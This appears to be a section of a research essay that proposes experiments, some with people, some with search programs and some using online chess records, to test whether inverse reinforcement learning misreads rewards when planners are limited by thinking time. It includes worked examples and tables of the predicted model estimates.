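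## Experiments that would test the claim about bounded agents

Researchers can't use tennis records to separate false beliefs from limited planning, because nobody varied either one. In a laboratory, they can vary thinking time, as Kim and colleagues suggest. The same people could play for the same money, first with two seconds to think and then with twenty. If an algorithm infers different rewards in the two cases, the cause is the thinking time or something that changes with it.

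Published experiments have already changed or measured how far ahead people plan. The main experiment, the tests on programs and the chess analysis proposed below are new, but they borrow parts of those experiments.

### Changing and measuring planning depth

In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (2016), Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues gave 15 students two seconds for each choice and another 15 0.7 seconds. In each round, a first choice led to one of two intermediate positions, and a second choice led to one of four end points. Each choice had a common outcome (70%) and a rare one (30%). One end point held a reward, which moved about every five rounds.

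People who plan both choices react to a win differently from people who plan only one. Suppose someone wins after their first choice had its common outcome and their second had its rare one. If they plan both choices, they switch their first choice in the next round, because the other option now offers the better route to the winning end point. If they plan only one choice ahead, they repeat their first choice to get back to the intermediate position that came before the win. Participants with more time and those with less both mixed the two patterns, but the two-choice pattern was stronger in those with more time (p = 0.011 after wins and 0.027 after rounds without a reward).

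Participants who planned only one choice ahead assigned each later choice a habitual value, a memory of how well it had turned out before. Without these values they would have been indifferent between the first choices, since neither brought an immediate reward. The two-step planner outside the café has no such memory, so an experiment meant to reproduce its mistake should use maps that participants haven't seen before.

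Large losses can also stop people from planning further ahead. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked 46 people to move among six states for two to eight moves, with a known gain or loss on every move. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. Participants tended to stop evaluating a path once they reached a large loss. They did this just as much in the groups where stopping cost them money because a bigger gain followed the loss.

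Huys and colleagues also, in effect, ran a small test of the wrong-reward reading. One of their models assumed that people plan to the end but attach their own value to each gain and loss, which is how an IRL algorithm would interpret the choices. For example, suppose a path loses 100 and then gains 140. A person who stops at the loss values the path at −100. The full-planning model includes the gain, so it has to value the loss at −240 to reach the same total. This model explained the choices less well than models that let people stop searching. The data could therefore distinguish a planning limit from an exaggerated dislike of losses, which is evidence against the impossibility reading for this task.

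Board games allow deeper planning. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board. In its model, a player scores positions by a weighted sum of patterns, searches ahead from the promising moves, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Over five sessions, the planning depth estimated by the model for 30 players rose by about a quarter of a move per session.

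Another 30 people played with 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Fitted depth rose with the time limit (p = 0.019), while the quality of the fitted pattern weights did not change significantly (p = 0.13). This resembles a test of whether an inferred reward stays constant when thinking time changes, but the weights describe how players judge a position, not what they want. The non-significant result also does not show that the quality of the weights stayed the same. Players overlooked patterns more often at the longest time limit, so the limit affected their attention as well as their depth.

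People may also plan further ahead because a problem requires it. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) analysed 65 people who attempted at least 80 of 90 puzzles on their phones. In each puzzle, they had under a minute to find a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. The planning required ranged from the nearest gem only to eight gems ahead. At each of the eight depths, people's first attempts most often resembled those of a planner with exactly the depth required. A distant goal therefore isn't necessarily beyond a person's search, at least when they have a minute to look for it.

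Two other patterns in how people solved the puzzles could mislead an IRL algorithm. Choices looked more random when a puzzle required deeper planning, so an analyst could mistake a limit on how far people plan ahead for noise. People also preferred routes through well-connected points to the shortest route, perhaps to avoid dead ends. An algorithm that assumes full planning might infer that they value those points in themselves.

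### The main experiment

The proposed experiment changes thinking time and the distance to the best goal separately, and keeps the payoff fixed:

1. Participants learn that a blue gem earns 8 points, a yellow gem earns 4, and each move costs half a point. Points convert to money. A short quiz checks that they know the values. For half of the participants, the experimenter swaps the colours, so that a general liking for blue cannot affect the average result.
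2. Each round shows a new map with four paths from the start. One path leads to a yellow gem, one to a blue gem and two to dead ends. On near maps, both gems are two moves away. On distant maps, the yellow gem is two moves away and the blue gem is six moves away, behind several forks.
3. The participant studies the map for 2 or 20 seconds, then has one second to pick a path. The computer plays out the best route along it, so nobody can continue planning on the way. Every participant completes rounds with both time limits, in alternating blocks.
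4. In some extra rounds, the map contains only one gem, and the participant has to pick the path that leads to it. These rounds measure how often people can find a distant gem when there is no doubt about what they are looking for. If people find the right path 47.5% of the time, they have really found it in 30% of rounds and guessed among four paths in the rest.
5. The analyst fits four models to the choices, separately for each time limit, then tests them on new rounds and new maps.

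The first model is standard IRL, which assumes full planning and the same noise level at both time limits. The second, noise-only IRL, also assumes full planning but estimates a separate noise level for each time limit. The third, the limit-aware model, assumes people miss a distant gem as often as they did in the one-gem rounds. The fourth is behaviour cloning.

The three reward models use the same features, the colour of the gem and the known penalty for moving. The maps and the number of rounds are the same at both time limits. Ambiguity and poor features should therefore cause similar errors at both time limits, whereas limited planning should cause larger errors when time is short.

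### What the models would infer

For example, suppose participants with 20 seconds plan fully and follow the Boltzmann formula with σ = 1. Leaving out the dead ends, they choose blue on 98% of near maps, where it is worth 4 points more than yellow, and on 88% of distant maps, where the longer walk reduces its advantage to 2 points. Suppose also that participants with 2 seconds find the distant blue gem 30% of the time and otherwise take yellow. They still choose blue on 98% of near maps, but on only 26% of distant ones.

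| Model | Blue's inferred advantage with 20 seconds (true value 4) | Blue's inferred advantage with 2 seconds (true value 4) | Predicted blue choices with 2 seconds, near and distant maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 4.0 | 1.6 | 84% and 41% |
| Noise-only IRL | 4.0 | 1.6 | 98% and 26% |
| Limit-aware model | 4.0 | 4.0 | 98% and 26% |
| Behaviour cloning | none | none | 98% and 26% |

Noise-only IRL infers the wrong reward from the rushed choices. It also estimates a noise level of 0.4, which would mean that people became less erratic when they had to hurry. It still fits those choices perfectly, so the experiment needs at least one more distance to expose the error. With the blue gem four moves away, noise-only IRL predicts that people will choose it 82% of the time. If they find it in 60% of these rounds, they will actually choose it 57% of the time.

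Fitting standard IRL separately to each kind of map would help show why the estimate falls under a deadline. In this example, the estimated advantage of blue from rushed choices is still 4 on near maps but about 1 on distant maps. If the estimate fell just as much on near maps, the deadline would have changed something other than planning depth.

### The constant-reward test

The payoff is the same at both time limits, so the inferred reward should be the same. Participants may care about things besides the score, so it helps to compare the two estimates with each other rather than with the scoring rules. For example, someone who finds long walks tedious will seem to value the distant gem less than the rules imply, but this should affect both estimates. The comparison assumes only that each participant wants the same things at both time limits.

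The analyst has to fit each condition separately, since a model that uses one reward for both would pass the test automatically. The inferred rewards will also change somewhat by chance, as Kim and colleagues' did between repeated runs of the same method, so a fair benchmark is the difference between rewards inferred from two halves of the data from the same time limit. With 60 distant rounds at each time limit, one person's 26% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The group average would be much more reliable than any individual's inferred reward.

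The analyst should also decide in advance how much change matters, and can use regret on new maps to do so. If a new map places the blue gem five moves further away than the yellow one, the extra walking costs 2.5 points, so blue is still better by 1.5. A program that estimates blue to be worth only 1.6 more than yellow takes the yellow gem and loses 1.5 points. On a map where both gems are equally near, the same program takes the blue gem and loses nothing. The new maps should cover a range of distances and include something the original ones lacked, such as one-way doors.

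| Reading of the claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Standard IRL predicts new rounds much worse than behaviour cloning, but only when time is short | Standard IRL predicts about as well as cloning at both time limits |
| Wrong reward | Standard IRL's estimate of blue's value falls on distant maps when time is short, while the limit-aware estimate stays constant | Standard IRL's estimate stays constant, although the one-gem rounds confirm that people found fewer distant gems |
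| Impossibility | No result could prove it, but the failure of many different limit-aware models would be weak support | A limit-aware model recovers the payoff from rushed choices and the one-gem rounds |
| Bad results | Regret on new maps is higher for the reward inferred from rushed choices | Regret is equally low for both rewards |

Other results would suggest that planning limits are not the cause. If standard IRL were equally wrong at both time limits, the likely causes would be ambiguity, poor features or motives other than the score. If noise-only IRL gave the same correct reward at every distance, an increase in random error would be enough to explain the effect of hurrying.

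### What else a deadline could change

Time pressure might change what people want as well as how far they plan. A rushed participant might, for example, care more about answering in time than about earning points. To check this, the experimenter could include rounds in which the map shows both complete routes and their total scores, so that participants still face the deadline but don't need to search. If people choose blue as often with 2 seconds as with 20 in these rounds, their goals have probably not changed.

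Short deadlines can also bring out habits. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned a response to each of four signals, and then the correct responses to two of them changed. People with four days of practice made more habitual errors than people with one session, but only when they had little time to prepare a response. The effect may depend on the task, since Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, report different results from two ways of testing for habits. Using a new map in every round, with the gems in different places, would give participants little chance to form habits.

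Another reason to alternate the time limits is that practice may change how deeply people plan. Players in van Opheusden and colleagues' study planned more deeply with experience. A theoretical model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* predicts that experienced agents plan less deeply, because they can rely on remembered values. If everyone did the 20-second rounds last, the analyst could not separate the effect of practice from the effect of the time limit.

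Limiting planning in a second way would make the results more convincing. Held et al. (2025) list cognitive load, stress and larger rewards among the things that affect how much people plan. For example, participants could memorise a string of digits while they study the map for 20 seconds. If this changed the inferred reward in the same way as a 2-second limit, the effect would be harder to attribute to the deadline. Stakes should stay the same throughout, because raising them could also change how much people plan.

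The limit-aware model may also be wrong, and small errors in it can greatly change the inferred preference. In the worked example, people find the distant gem 30% of the time. If the estimate from the one-gem rounds had been 35%, the model would have inferred an advantage of 2.8 for blue instead of 4, and with an estimate of 28% it would have inferred 6.8. Such errors are plausible because people may search harder for a gem when it is the only one on the map. Testing more distances would make the inferred preference less sensitive to these errors.

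Eye movements could provide a check on planning depth that doesn't depend on choices. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) compares where people look before they move with the shortest paths through one, two, three or four goals, and takes the number of goals in the closest match as their planning depth. In the proposed experiment, the analyst could check whether people who chose yellow had looked along the path to the blue gem. Someone who studied the whole path and still chose yellow may have wanted yellow.

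### Programs with a limit on computation

A cheaper version of the experiment would replace people with a search program whose objective is known, and vary only the limit on its search. Jacob and colleagues also limited search in their simulated mazes, but this experiment would directly measure the error in the inferred reward and control for noise.

The control is a second program with no cap that makes random moves just often enough to earn the same average reward as the capped one. Only the capped program makes systematic mistakes. If IRL recovers the objective from the control but not from the capped program, poor performance alone cannot explain the failure.

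The gem maps would work for this test, and so would a board game with an unusual objective. For example, a chess program could receive a bonus worth a tenth of a win for each knight it still has at the end of the game. IRL would then have to estimate the size of the bonus. The caps could range from a few search steps to many thousands. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) provides a human-scale cap of 636 steps, the average fitted to experienced players of the four-in-a-row game, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead.

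Game programs usually estimate the value of the position where their search stops, much as Keramati and colleagues' participants used habitual values. If that estimate already includes the bonus for knights, the cap on search may do little harm. The experimenter should therefore run one version with the bonus in the estimate and one without it.

A language model could also serve as the demonstrator. The experimenter would state the payoff in the instructions and limit how much the model can write before it answers, to 50 words in one condition and 5,000 in the other. This is easy to run, but the model's objective is less certain than a search program's, because the model may not pursue exactly the stated payoff. Near maps and rounds with the routes already drawn would help check whether it does.

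Results from programs would show whether a planning limit alone can distort an inferred reward, but not how large the distortion is in people, who also stop planning at large losses and overlook patterns. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) notes that expert players are believed to search far fewer positions than artificial systems do, so a program with a high planning limit would be a poor substitute for a person.

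### Chess records with different time limits

Online chess already provides a large amount of human data. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, found two positions that occurred often in games on the website Lichess. The games' time limits ranged from one minute per player for the whole game to 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move.

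In the first position, a chess program picks the same move whether it searches one move ahead or fifteen. In the second, it picks a bishop move after a shallow search, but a deep search finds a queen move that raises the estimated chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Kuperwajs and colleagues collected 12,384 moves from the first position and 12,786 from the second. With more time, up to a point, players chose better moves in the second position but not in the first.

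These positions could serve as the near and distant maps of a constant-reward test. The analyst would fit IRL separately to the moves made under each time limit, with a reward for winning and smaller rewards for immediate results such as capturing a piece. If rushed players choose the bishop move more often, an algorithm that assumes full planning has to infer that they like something the move achieves. If limited planning is the real cause, this apparent liking should fade as the time limit grows, and no such change should occur in the first position. The test would need hundreds of positions of each kind, because the algorithm could explain the moves in just two positions in many ways.

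If time pressure simply added noise to players' choices, their moves should be more varied when they were rushed. Kuperwajs and colleagues found that, across all players, the variety of moves stayed about the same at every time limit. Among stronger players in the second position, however, variety fell when they had more time, so noise may explain part of the change.

Players choose their own time limits, as in Jacob and colleagues' chess data, and this can bias the results. Following the same players across several time limits would reduce that bias. The analyst could also use the time left on the clock, which had largely similar effects in Kuperwajs and colleagues' data, although the time left depends on how the player has used their time so far.

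The clock also has to be part of the state. A player who runs out of time loses, so a simple move that takes a second to find can be the right choice in a one-minute game and a poor one in a slower game. An algorithm that ignored the clock would infer different preferences from the two games, even if the player planned perfectly. No one assigns these players a payoff, and some may care more about an exciting game than about winning. Researchers can therefore use chess records to test whether an inferred reward changes with thinking time, but not to determine which inferred reward is correct.
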